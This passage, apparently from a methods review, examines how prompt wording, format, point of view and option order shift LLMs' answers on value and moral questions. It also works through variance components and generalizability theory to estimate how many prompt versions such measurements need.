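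Some of the remaining switches may be sensible because the paraphrase asks a different question. A single author checked the paraphrases and adjusted about 7 per cent of them. In the paper's example, one paraphrase of "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who favours tuition fees with generous grants could answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase.

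The scoring method can also create apparent switches. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. Much of the measured sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and likelihood scoring, and it fell substantially when another model judged the answers instead. The study used tasks with correct answers, but the same thing could happen with questions about values. For example, a program that recognizes "Yes" but not "I'd support that" could record a change when a model has only worded the same answer differently.

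### Nearly 3,000 quarrels from Reddit

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of how much answers vary when the wording changes and how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 responded to each post by blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or by asking for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote eleven altered versions of each post.

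Three of the alterations were what van Nuenen and Sachdeva call surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant one. These edits flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. The models also judged each original post three times, and the three verdicts did not all match for 8.3 per cent of posts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore conclude that the effects of surface edits are mostly within the noise.

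The two percentages measure different things, however. The 8.3 per cent counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree. Suppose that a model wavers between two verdicts on a post and gives the more common one with probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{three runs disagree}) = 3p(1-p),$$

$$P(\text{new run differs from majority}) = p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)].$$

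Dividing the second by the first gives $\frac{1}{3}[1+4p(1-p)]$. If the posts had stayed exactly the same, the share of verdicts flipped by chance would therefore have been between one third and two thirds of the published noise floor, whatever the value of $p$. The last column below applies this ratio to each model.

| Model | Surface edits | Point-of-view changes | Three repeats disagree | Flips to expect from chance |
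|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |

By this measure, surface edits changed verdicts more often than chance would in three of the four models, but only by a few percentage points. This isn't quite an estimate of the effect of paraphrasing, because the edits change a story's content instead of its wording. Most of the edits were harmless, but one example deletes the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details could easily matter.

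Changes to the point of view had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Third-person versions, in which "I" became "the main person", flipped 27.3 per cent. First-person versions kept the narrator but dropped the forum's own language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" These still flipped 21.3 per cent, a surprising rate for near-paraphrases. Perhaps the abbreviation moves verdicts towards those of the forum's commenters, who usually side with the narrator. The paper also describes evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so different instructions may account for part of the effect.

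A verdict with five categories can flip in more ways than a "yes" or "no", which matters when comparing these figures with Madur's. Across all eleven alterations, 12.4 per cent of verdicts flipped, but only 58 per cent of those flips changed whether the narrator was blamed. Counting only those flips, the rate would be about 7 per cent.

On posts where a model's verdict varied more between repeats of the same text, it also tended to flip more often when the text changed. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Part of this correlation comes from random variation, since a verdict that varies between repeats will flip more often even if nobody edits the post. Repeating each item a few times is therefore a less reliable way to find the items that need many paraphrases than the correlation suggests.

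### Asking for the verdict in a different way

In another experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the stories the same and changed how they asked for a judgment. One version asked the model for its explanation before the verdict instead of after. Another moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task before the user's text. On 100 unaltered posts, these changes flipped 22.8 and 22.5 per cent of verdicts. Across a sample of 1,200 posts, most of them altered, verdicts from pairs of these structured prompts matched only 67.6 per cent of the time.

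That last figure probably understates agreement on ordinary posts. The sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, but the most stable one, which blames the other party, made up 55.6 per cent of the full data. Across all the prompt formats, including one with no instructions, posts with that verdict changed verdict 40.5 per cent of the time, and the rest did so about 80 per cent of the time. Weighting the four verdicts equally gives an average of 71 per cent. Weighting them by their frequency in the full data lowers it to about 58 per cent, which is still large.

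With no instructions, the models simply gave advice. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of replies to unaltered posts contained no verdict. Another model sorted this advice into categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66.1 per cent of replies. Part of the shift may therefore be misclassification, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it. The models seem to judge people harshly when asked for a judgment and otherwise to offer support.

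Four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the 1,200-post sample when the wording changed.

### Leading questions and opposites

Some rewordings keep a question's topic but push the model toward an answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of rewording yes-or-no questions: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with an antonym, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, and adding a stronger phrase of the same kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms made answers especially inconsistent. The analysis suggests that some of these tendencies are present after initial training and that later training doesn't fully remove them.

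Wording that seeks agreement can also reduce it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared questions ending in "right?" with questions ending in "maybe?" across 106 models. "Maybe?" drew more agreement from 103 of them, by 27.3 points on average, and the gap appeared in both old and new models. In 35 models, "right?" significantly lowered agreement compared with a neutral question. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?"

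Part of this gap comes from a change of meaning, even though only the last word of the sentence differs. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" claims less than "I should go with Luna, right?", so it is reasonable to agree with the first and reject the second. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* makes the same point. Averaging over both confident and tentative paraphrases would therefore mix the effect of the user's apparent certainty with the effect of the claim's strength.

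Opposites cause trouble even for models that otherwise seem steady. In the personality survey that Chidichimo and colleagues used, some items describe opposite traits, so agreeing with both is at least odd. People gave answers on the same side of the scale to about 8 per cent of these pairs. For Scout the figure was 21 per cent and for Qwen 24 per cent. Scout was the model that repeated its answers to identical items 93 per cent of the time, so low repeat variance is no protection against contradicting oneself. (A few such pairs are understandable, since a person can be quiet at work and loud at home.)

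### The order of the questions and of the options

If a model can still see the other questions in a survey, they are part of the prompt too. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave 25 openly available models two personality questionnaires totaling 71 items. They shuffled the items into 250 different orders, kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and ran most of the tests at temperature zero. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

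A model would show a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answered "4" in 90% of orders and "5" in the other 10%, since $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, which seems a lot to conclude from movements of that size.

They also had a Qwen model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two authors checked and improved. Paraphrasing added no significant spread beyond what shuffling already produced in 19 smaller models, but it did in the four models with 50 billion parameters or more. The large models' answers varied less to begin with, so this doesn't mean they are more sensitive to wording overall. In the small models, the effect of order may have been large enough to hide the effect of wording.

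Large models also gave more consistent answers when they could see their earlier ones, while small models became much less consistent. This fits the suspicion that asking for five paraphrases in one list helps a large model make its answers match each other.

Models now differ a great deal in how much the order of the answer options affects their answers. Kamal and colleagues found that reordering the options changed answers far more than rewording the instruction did. Chidichimo and colleagues reversed the options of a question on how closely people follow politics, which the American National Election Studies had asked people in both orders. Reversing the options lowered the share of people choosing one of the end options by about 4.4 percentage points. It lowered Mistral's share by 10.6 points, but changed the share for GPT-5.6 Sol, Scout and Qwen by half a point or less. Results from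 one question can't show that newer models have overcome the problem, but they show that correcting for option order may matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for another.

### Why totals move less than single answers

If a model's answers shift in both directions, many of them can change while its overall position stays roughly the same, as GPT-3.5's did on the Political Compass Test.

The size of the questionnaire helps to explain this. Suppose that rewording flips each answer with probability $f$, independently and equally often in either direction. The share of statements that the model supports will then change by a random amount with a standard deviation of

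$$\sqrt{f/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of statements. If a tenth of the answers flip, this is 10 percentage points for a questionnaire of 10 statements, 4 points for 62 and 0.6 points for 2,701.

The last number is the count of Dutch parliamentary motions in Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They asked models to vote for or against these motions, along with 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. To place the models politically, they fitted a formula relating real parties' votes to expert ratings of those parties, then applied it to the models' votes. The ratings used two scales, one for economic policy and one running from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. In tests that left out one party at a time, votes accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

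The models were in the centre or on the centre-left in all three countries, and Chen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they paraphrased the prompts. Most of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the others include GPT-3.5. Single answers from models of this kind tend to be unstable. Many different politicians wrote the benchmark's motions, so no single writer's phrasing can dominate the total.

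But "centre-left" is a broad label, and a model's total could shift by a fairly large amount and still fit it. The models also sat close together on the chart, so even a shift too small to change their general positions could change which one came out furthest left. Ranking models therefore requires steadier totals than finding out which side of the centre they are on.

Adding more questions also doesn't help when the changes mostly go one way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits moved about as many verdicts in each direction, so the overall distribution of blame hardly changed. But when they changed how they asked for the verdict, the model cleared a narrator it had previously blamed in 1,715 cases and did the reverse in only 395. That imbalance shifts the overall distribution as well as individual verdicts, and adding thousands of posts would only make the estimate of the shift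 more precise.

### Which changes matter most

Plain paraphrases of a yes-or-no question about values seem to be among the weaker influences on recent models' answers. When each version has its own prompt, paraphrasing changes perhaps one answer in ten or fewer. Some of those answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same, and others probably changed because of a difference in meaning that the checks missed. Changing the task format or the point of view altered more than a fifth of verdicts, and in one case the format shifted the totals by nearly 30 points. Antonyms, opposite items and phrases that signal what the user thinks also had large effects, and there is no clear sign that the effect of tags such as "maybe?" is disappearing in newer models.

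*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, a paper on models' moral judgments, ranks the influences differently, naming wording and grammar as the largest driver of the shifts it found. The disagreement may arise partly from how studies categorize changes. Turning "right?" into "maybe?", "approve" into "oppose" or "AITA" into "Am I at fault" changes only a few words, so a study could reasonably count any of these as a wording change. A ranking also depends on what else a study varies, since wording can easily come first in an experiment that never changes the format.

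The evidence on plain paraphrases is also weakest for questions with four or five ordered options, which many value surveys use. Madur asked for binary verdicts, Alhetelah and Ahmad allowed "yes", "no" or "neither", and ValueConsistency mostly uses two options. On an ordered scale, a model can move from "rather important" to "very important" without reversing its view, and Tosato and colleagues found that paraphrases added this kind of spread in large models. For a yes-or-no item, though, a researcher who can run 120 prompts would probably learn more from ten good wordings crossed with both polarities, both option orders and three response formats than from 120 wordings in a single format.

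## How many versions are enough

Ten wordings was a rough suggestion for a yes-or-no item. Calculating the number properly requires estimates of the wording variance and the repeat variance, and a decision about how much error is acceptable. The number also depends on the claim being made. A score for one model on one item can need dozens of versions, while a score for a long questionnaire may need only two or three per item.

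### One hundred calls

Suppose a researcher puts $k$ versions of an item to a model and repeats each one $m$ times. Reply $r$ to version $j$ is

$$y_{jr} = \mu + w_j + e_{jr},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the wordings the researcher might have used, $w_j$ is the pull of this wording and $e_{jr}$ is chance. Every repeat of a version has the same $w_j$, so the average contains only $k$ separate draws of the wording effect, but $km$ separate draws of chance. If all the draws are independent, the variance of the average is

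$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km},$$

with $\sigma_w^2$ for the wording variance and $\sigma_e^2$ for the repeat variance. The standard error is the square root of this.

Suppose a model says "yes" 60 per cent of the time overall, and its probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings. The wording variance is then 0.04 and the repeat variance is 0.20. The researcher can make 100 calls.

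| Versions | Repeats of each | Wording part | Repeat part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0020 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.049 |

Someone who repeated a single version 100 times would probably not notice the problem, because the standard error calculated from the replies alone would be $\sqrt{0.20/100} \approx 0.045$, less than a quarter of the true figure. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated the same mistake with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model answers, but used a language model as the judge. With one judge and one prompt, nominal 95 per cent intervals had reasonable coverage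 with 100 contests but contained the target only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt.

Every row of the table has the same repeat part, since it depends only on the total number of calls. On precision alone, then, the best design uses each version once. The argument for repeats is that versions cost something to write and check. If one version costs as much as $c$ calls, the most efficient number of repeats is

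$$m = \sqrt{c\,\sigma_e^2/\sigma_w^2},$$

which is 10 for $c = 20$ and 50 for $c = 500$. A few minutes of a careful reader's time could easily cost as much as 500 calls to a cheap model, so a small set of well-checked versions with many repeats is less foolish than the table makes it look.

### Estimating the two variances

Turning the formula round gives the number of versions for a target standard error $s$:

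$$k = \frac{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}{s^2}.$$

With five repeats and the same variances, a standard error of 0.10 takes 8 versions, 0.05 takes 32, and 0.03 takes 89.

A wording variance of 0.04 is plausible. The three steadier models that Alhetelah and Ahmad tested gave their most common answer to about 90 per cent of a question's paraphrases. If only two answers were possible, the average wording variance would be between about 0.05, if a model split evenly on a few items and never switched on the rest, and 0.09, if it switched at the same rate on every item. Running the models at temperature zero exaggerates these figures.

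A pilot, say ten versions with five repeats each, is the sensible way to estimate the variances for a particular model and item. The variance of the ten version averages estimates $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2/m$, so the researcher has to subtract the repeat part, $\sigma_e^2/m$, to get the wording variance. In the example, the variance of the averages would be about 0.08, double the wording variance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which alters the prompts of capability benchmarks, splits the variance of scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. Its headline results combine the last two, so it treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

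Even after the subtraction, a pilot of ten versions gives an imprecise estimate of how much wording effects vary. If the effects are roughly normal, the pilot gives their standard deviation only to within about a quarter either way, and noise from repeats adds to that error.

Each repeat must also be a new reply from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model marks the answers. An intermediary service had at first answered 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls with a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the repeat variance appear to be zero. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model marked 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Identical scores give a reliability of 1.000 however bad the marking is, and the pilot could not measure the effect of wording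 because the wording never changed. *Three Ways* proposes marking the same responses under several phrasings of the instructions instead.

At temperature zero, genuine repeats add very little too. In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two courses of action in 225 short scenarios, 30 or 50 times each. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable replies, equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones.

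Ten versions is a popular choice with some support. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each everyday request to test how well models follow instructions, and found that ten were enough for a stable estimate of the variability. The average can still be imprecise, though. For Llama-2-70B, the standard deviation across versions of a request was 15.6 points out of 100, so an average over ten independent versions would have a standard error of about 5 points for any one request.

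Cao and colleagues recommend reporting a model's worst result alongside its average. For the same model, the worst result was 9.4 and the average was 29.2. Worst results from sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because the worst result depends on how many versions there are. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten versions and 5.0 for 100.

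### Twenty rewordings that count as four

The formulas so far assume independent wording effects, which rewordings from one generator don't have, because they share its habits. If the wording effects of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the wording part of the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho],$$

which is what a smaller number of independent versions would give:

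$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

As $k$ grows, the effective number of independent versions approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.2, twenty versions are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and the limit is 5. In the 100-call example, this correlation raises the standard error of twenty versions with five repeats each from 0.063 to 0.108. Using a hundred different versions lowers it only to 0.102.

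*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to a model that rates the same answer ten times. On the VerifyBench test, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Across all the study's conditions, the projected limit with unlimited ratings was between 1.04 and 3.13 independent ratings. The same model produced all the ratings from an unchanged prompt, so answers to good paraphrases may well be much less correlated.

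Versions from a single source can't reveal this correlation, because the shared part of the wording variance adds nothing to the spread between them. In the example with $\rho = 0.2$, 0.008 of the wording variance is shared and 0.032 is visible. A researcher who uses only the visible part would report a standard error of 0.060 instead of the true 0.108. Estimating the shared part requires versions from several sources. If four generators with unrelated habits wrote five versions each, the standard error would be 0.075, with no additional versions or calls.

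The same arithmetic applies to any set of prompts made up of groups. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten survey items, with the wording unchanged, under 30 system prompts. The prompts combined ten descriptions of an ordinary human respondent with three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. For effects of this kind, the study has only three versions, because its 30 prompts use only three tones.

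### Generalizability theory

Value scores usually come from several items, and researchers often want to compare several models, so wording is one of many sources of error. Generalizability theory separates error by source, whereas older test theory splits a score into a true part and a single error term. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard later treatment.

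The object of measurement here is a model's position. A facet is a condition the researcher could have chosen differently, such as the version of the question, the order of the options or the occasion of the reply. Each facet, and each combination of facets, has a variance component, its contribution to the spread in scores. Researchers estimate these components in a first study, then use them to project the error of designs that nobody has run.

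A facet can be random or fixed. Messing treats prompt variants as random, because the aim is to generalize to all the variants that might have been drawn, and treats temperature as fixed. If a company's product always uses one system prompt, the prompt can be treated as fixed in claims about that product, and the effect of its wording is then part of the result instead of error. The projections for a random facet work only if all the versions measure the same construct, which can't be checked with the formula.

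Whether a wording effect counts as error also depends on the comparison. Suppose several models answer the same $k$ versions $m$ times each. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of the models' true positions, $\sigma_v^2$ the part of the wording variance that moves every model alike, and $\sigma_{pv}^2$ the part that differs from model to model. The relative error, which matters for comparing models, is

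$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{pv}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}.$$

The absolute error, which matters for a claim such as "this model supports euthanasia 60 per cent of the time", also includes the shared part:

$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{k} + \sigma_\delta^2.$$

A rewording that raises every model's support by ten points makes all their scores wrong but leaves the comparison between them intact. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance that isn't relative error,

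$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_\delta^2},$$

and the version with $\sigma_\Delta^2$ in place of $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the index of dependability. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both for a design with models and prompts as facets.

To continue the example, suppose that 0.03 of the wording variance comes from shifts shared by all models and 0.01 from shifts that differ between models, and that the models' true positions have a variance of 0.01. With twenty versions and five repeats, the relative error is 0.0025 and the absolute error is 0.004, so $G$ is 0.80 and the index of dependability is 0.71. Researchers often ask for 0.80 when a decision depends on a score and accept 0.70 for research.

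A coefficient of 0.80 sounds better than it is. Anand uses the smallest difference between two models that stands out from the error:

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

In the example this is 0.14, so two models would have to differ by 14 percentage points before the data could separate them.

For each model and item, Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviation across repeats to the standard deviation across prompts and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-item pairs, and they recommend leaving such items out when drawing conclusions about a model's culture. But the ratio describes one reply to one prompt, so it is more useful for estimating how many versions an item needs than for deciding whether to discard it. If a ratio of 1 came entirely from independent wording effects, four prompts would be enough for a coefficient of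 0.80. On the same assumption, the worst pair in the study, with a ratio of 5.56, would need about 124.

### Items and shared instructions

For a score that averages $I$ items, each with its own $k$ versions, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Ik} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Ikm},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between items. Suppose this is 0.03, the other variances are as before, and the researcher has 1,000 calls. Ten items with ten versions and ten repeats give a standard error of 0.060. Spending the calls on fifty versions per item, with two repeats each, lowers it only to 0.057. Fifty items with two versions and ten repeats each give 0.035.

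So once each item has a few versions, a researcher measuring a broad value usually gains more from adding items than from adding wordings. If the claim is only about those ten items, such as how a model answers one particular questionnaire, the item term drops out. The standard error with ten versions is then 0.024, and there is little need to reduce it further.

Adding items does not reduce the error from an instruction that every item shares. If instructions shift the whole score with a variance of 0.01, a study with one instruction has a standard error of at least 0.10, even with a million items. Anand found the same kind of limit for benchmarks with a single judge. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the coefficient could not exceed 0.600 however many questions it contained. Drawing the judge from a panel of six current models, without the weak and outdated ones, raised the limit to 0.798.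 Adding a second judge helped more than adding any number of questions, and a second instruction should likewise help a long questionnaire more than extra items would.

### Five ways of asking about shutdown

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is the most complete worked example of these methods applied to models' preferences. It covers 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system's welfare, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations and being under human oversight. Hung tested eight models on these outcomes in August 2026, using five formats and five repeats. In one format, the model chose between two described states. In two others, it collected points until the stated penalty became too high, with the penalty described in numbers or in words. In the fourth, it gave a rate of exchange between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted its own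 choice.

Because the formats use different units, Hung standardized the scores within each combination of model and format. The method also required a score in every cell, so the analysis covers five models and leaves out three that had gaps. Hermes often ran out of space before answering, Llama returned some malformed replies, and Claude refused 18 per cent of the time and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question.

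The variance component for how models differ in their ordering of the outcomes, whatever the format, was 0.0279. The component for how those differences change with the format was 0.1963, and the component for repeats was 0.3279. With five formats and five repeats,

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} \approx 0.348.$$

With one format and one reply, nothing divides the error terms and the coefficient falls to 0.051. With five formats and endless repeats the last term vanishes, and the coefficient still reaches only 0.415. Solving for the number of formats that would give 0.80 with five repeats,

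$$n = \frac{0.80}{1 - 0.80} \times \frac{0.1963 + 0.3279/5}{0.0279} \approx 37.5,$$

or about 38.

Hung varied the format and kept the wording within each format the same, so this number doesn't estimate how many paraphrases a study needs. The original plan included a wording facet, but the study ran only one level of it. Changes of format tend to move answers much more than plain paraphrases do, so the number for paraphrases would probably be smaller. The existing decompositions with a phrasing facet don't show how many paraphrases are enough either. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the system prompt around fixed items, *Brittlebench* used tasks with correct answers, and *Three Ways* dealt with marking instructions.

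The 0.348 is also narrower than it may seem. It concerns only what sets one model's ordering apart from another's. Hung found another large component, 0.3124, for formats that raise or lower an outcome for all models alike, and this drops out because it is not a relative error between models. The models also shared part of their ordering, with a component of 0.1883. Someone who only wants to know how a single model ranks the outcomes should count the shared ordering as signal and the shared format effect as error:

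$$\frac{0.1883 + 0.0279}{0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25} \approx 0.65.$$

By the same calculation, 11 formats would be enough to reach 0.80. Hung writes that a study with one format reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. That is true of the distinctive part of the profile, but the figure for the whole ordering would be about a fifth.

Averaging over outcomes hides even larger differences. For human oversight alone, the coefficient with five formats was 0.894. Hung's components imply that three formats would have been enough to reach 0.80 for that outcome, but that shutdown would have needed about 46. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated variance between models was zero, so adding formats would not raise the coefficient. There is no reason to expect the same number of versions to suit every item in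 a value survey.

### When a projection goes wrong

Projecting from five formats to 38 assumes that the other 33 would be new draws from the same population. Hung's five formats were not very independent of one another. Averaged over the models, the forced choice and the self-prediction gave nearly the same ordering of outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two formats based on collecting points correlated at 0.86. The forced choice had almost no correlation with the numerical points format (0.01) and a negative one with the verbal format ($-0.29$). Adding another 33 variations on the forced choice would produce a high coefficient, but we would learn very little about whether different formats agree.

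One faulty version can also greatly inflate the estimated variance from wording. Messing estimated this variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using four prompts. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across them, and wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the overall score. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If Messing had kept it and counted those replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. A researcher could then have concluded that MMLU needs dozens of prompts, when removing the faulty one was enough.

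The other facets can have the same effect. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed how favourably models describe brands in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26 per cent of the fitted variance. When English was excluded, it accounted for 5 per cent of a smaller total.

Even with sound data, the coefficient is often very uncertain, because it depends on the variance between models and most studies have few models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Because of this uncertainty, Anand prefers the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't use the variance between models. Its interval was only about 7 per cent either way, while the interval for the variance between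 models was wider than the estimate itself. A projected number of versions is therefore better treated as a starting point, and the researcher can recalculate and add versions if the full study's estimates disagree with the pilot's.

### Spending fewer calls

Crossing every item with every instruction quickly gets expensive, and most of the combinations add little. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, using three prompts and three judges reduced the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

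A simple way to reduce the number of prompts is to give each item only some of the instructions, in rotation. With 62 items and ten instructions, the full design has 620 prompts. Giving the first item instructions 1 and 2, the second item instructions 3 and 4, and so on reduces this to 124, and every instruction still appears 12 or 13 times. The researcher can no longer estimate how each instruction affects the answers to each item, but can still average over all ten instructions.

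PromptEval goes further and estimates the results for the missing combinations. As Didenko and colleagues describe it, the method spreads a limited number of calls over many prompt templates and fits a model from item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing agencies use to compare pupils who sat different questions. On MMLU it recovered the distribution of scores across 100 templates for the cost of two ordinary evaluations. A simple model of this family, for template $v$ and question $i$, is

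$$\log\frac{p_{iv}}{1-p_{iv}} = a_v + b_i.$$

Each template has one effect, $a_v$, and each question has one difficulty, $b_i$. If a template does well on the few questions it is used with, after adjusting for their difficulty, the model predicts that it would do well on the rest.

This borrowing works only if a template has a similar effect on every question. That assumption may be reasonable for instructions in a value survey, once the researcher has recoded the answers, but it can fail badly with reversed items. An instruction that makes a model say "yes" more often raises the score on a positively worded item and lowers it on the reversed one, so it has no single effect to estimate. Paraphrases allow almost no borrowing because each belongs to only one item, and ten new wordings of a question about family provide no information about how to word one about taxes. For paraphrases, it is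 usually better to reduce the number of runs by cutting the repeats.

Some direct evidence supports spending calls on variety. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged answers either six times, or three times with each ordering of the answers. With the same number of calls, balancing the order raised agreement slightly, from 60.9 to 62.5 per cent with GPT-4 and from 55.6 to 58.7 per cent with ChatGPT.

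### Rankings and scores

A study can have low relative error but high absolute error, meaning that it ranks models accurately but measures their scores inaccurately. Didenko and colleagues tested this with scenarios that each had two legitimate choices. They scored the models on two axes, from obedient to emancipative values and from sacred to secular values. The scenarios placed the model in four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging what another person had done.

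Averaged over the 20 models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.573 for agents and 0.797 for judges of other people's behaviour. Reporting either figure as the models' position would be misleading. To see whether the order of the models changed as well, Didenko and colleagues ranked them within each role and calculated Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $n$ models under $L$ conditions, without ties, it is

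$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{L^2(n^3 - n)},$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. It is 1 if every condition gives the same order, and about $1/L$ if the orders are random, so a value of 0.5 is respectable for four conditions and no better than chance for two. The average correlation between pairs of rankings, $(LW - 1)/(L - 1)$, is easier to interpret.

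| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 (at most 0.80) | 0.35 (at most 0.56) |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The limits in brackets are the averages to expect from models whose order never changed. They are below 1 because each role had different scenarios. The rows for language and temperature cover 11 models.

The models' overall order was more stable than their scores, mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis depending on the role, and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. A study like this can identify the most and least emancipative models, but it shouldn't be used to rank two models near the middle.

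Didenko and colleagues conclude that the procedure is robust to incidental changes in how a prompt is phrased, but they tested no rewordings. For capability tests, they cite evidence that rewording can change how models rank. In 10 of the 25 tasks that Mizrahi and colleagues examined, the concordance of model rankings across instructions was below 0.55. Stable ranks don't rule out bias, either. The options always came in the same order, and the emancipative or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score as more emancipative or secular in every role, which would make its rank more stable.

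### Resampling versions and items

For one item, a researcher can calculate a valid standard error without estimating the two variances separately. The researcher averages the repeats within each version, takes the standard deviation of the $k$ version averages, and divides by $\sqrt{k}$. The spread of those averages already reflects both the wording effects and the chance variation that remains after averaging the repeats. In the example with twenty independent versions, the standard deviation of the averages is about 0.28, which gives the same standard error as the formula, 0.063. With few versions, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval should be larger than 1.96. It is 2.26 for ten versions and 2.78 for five.

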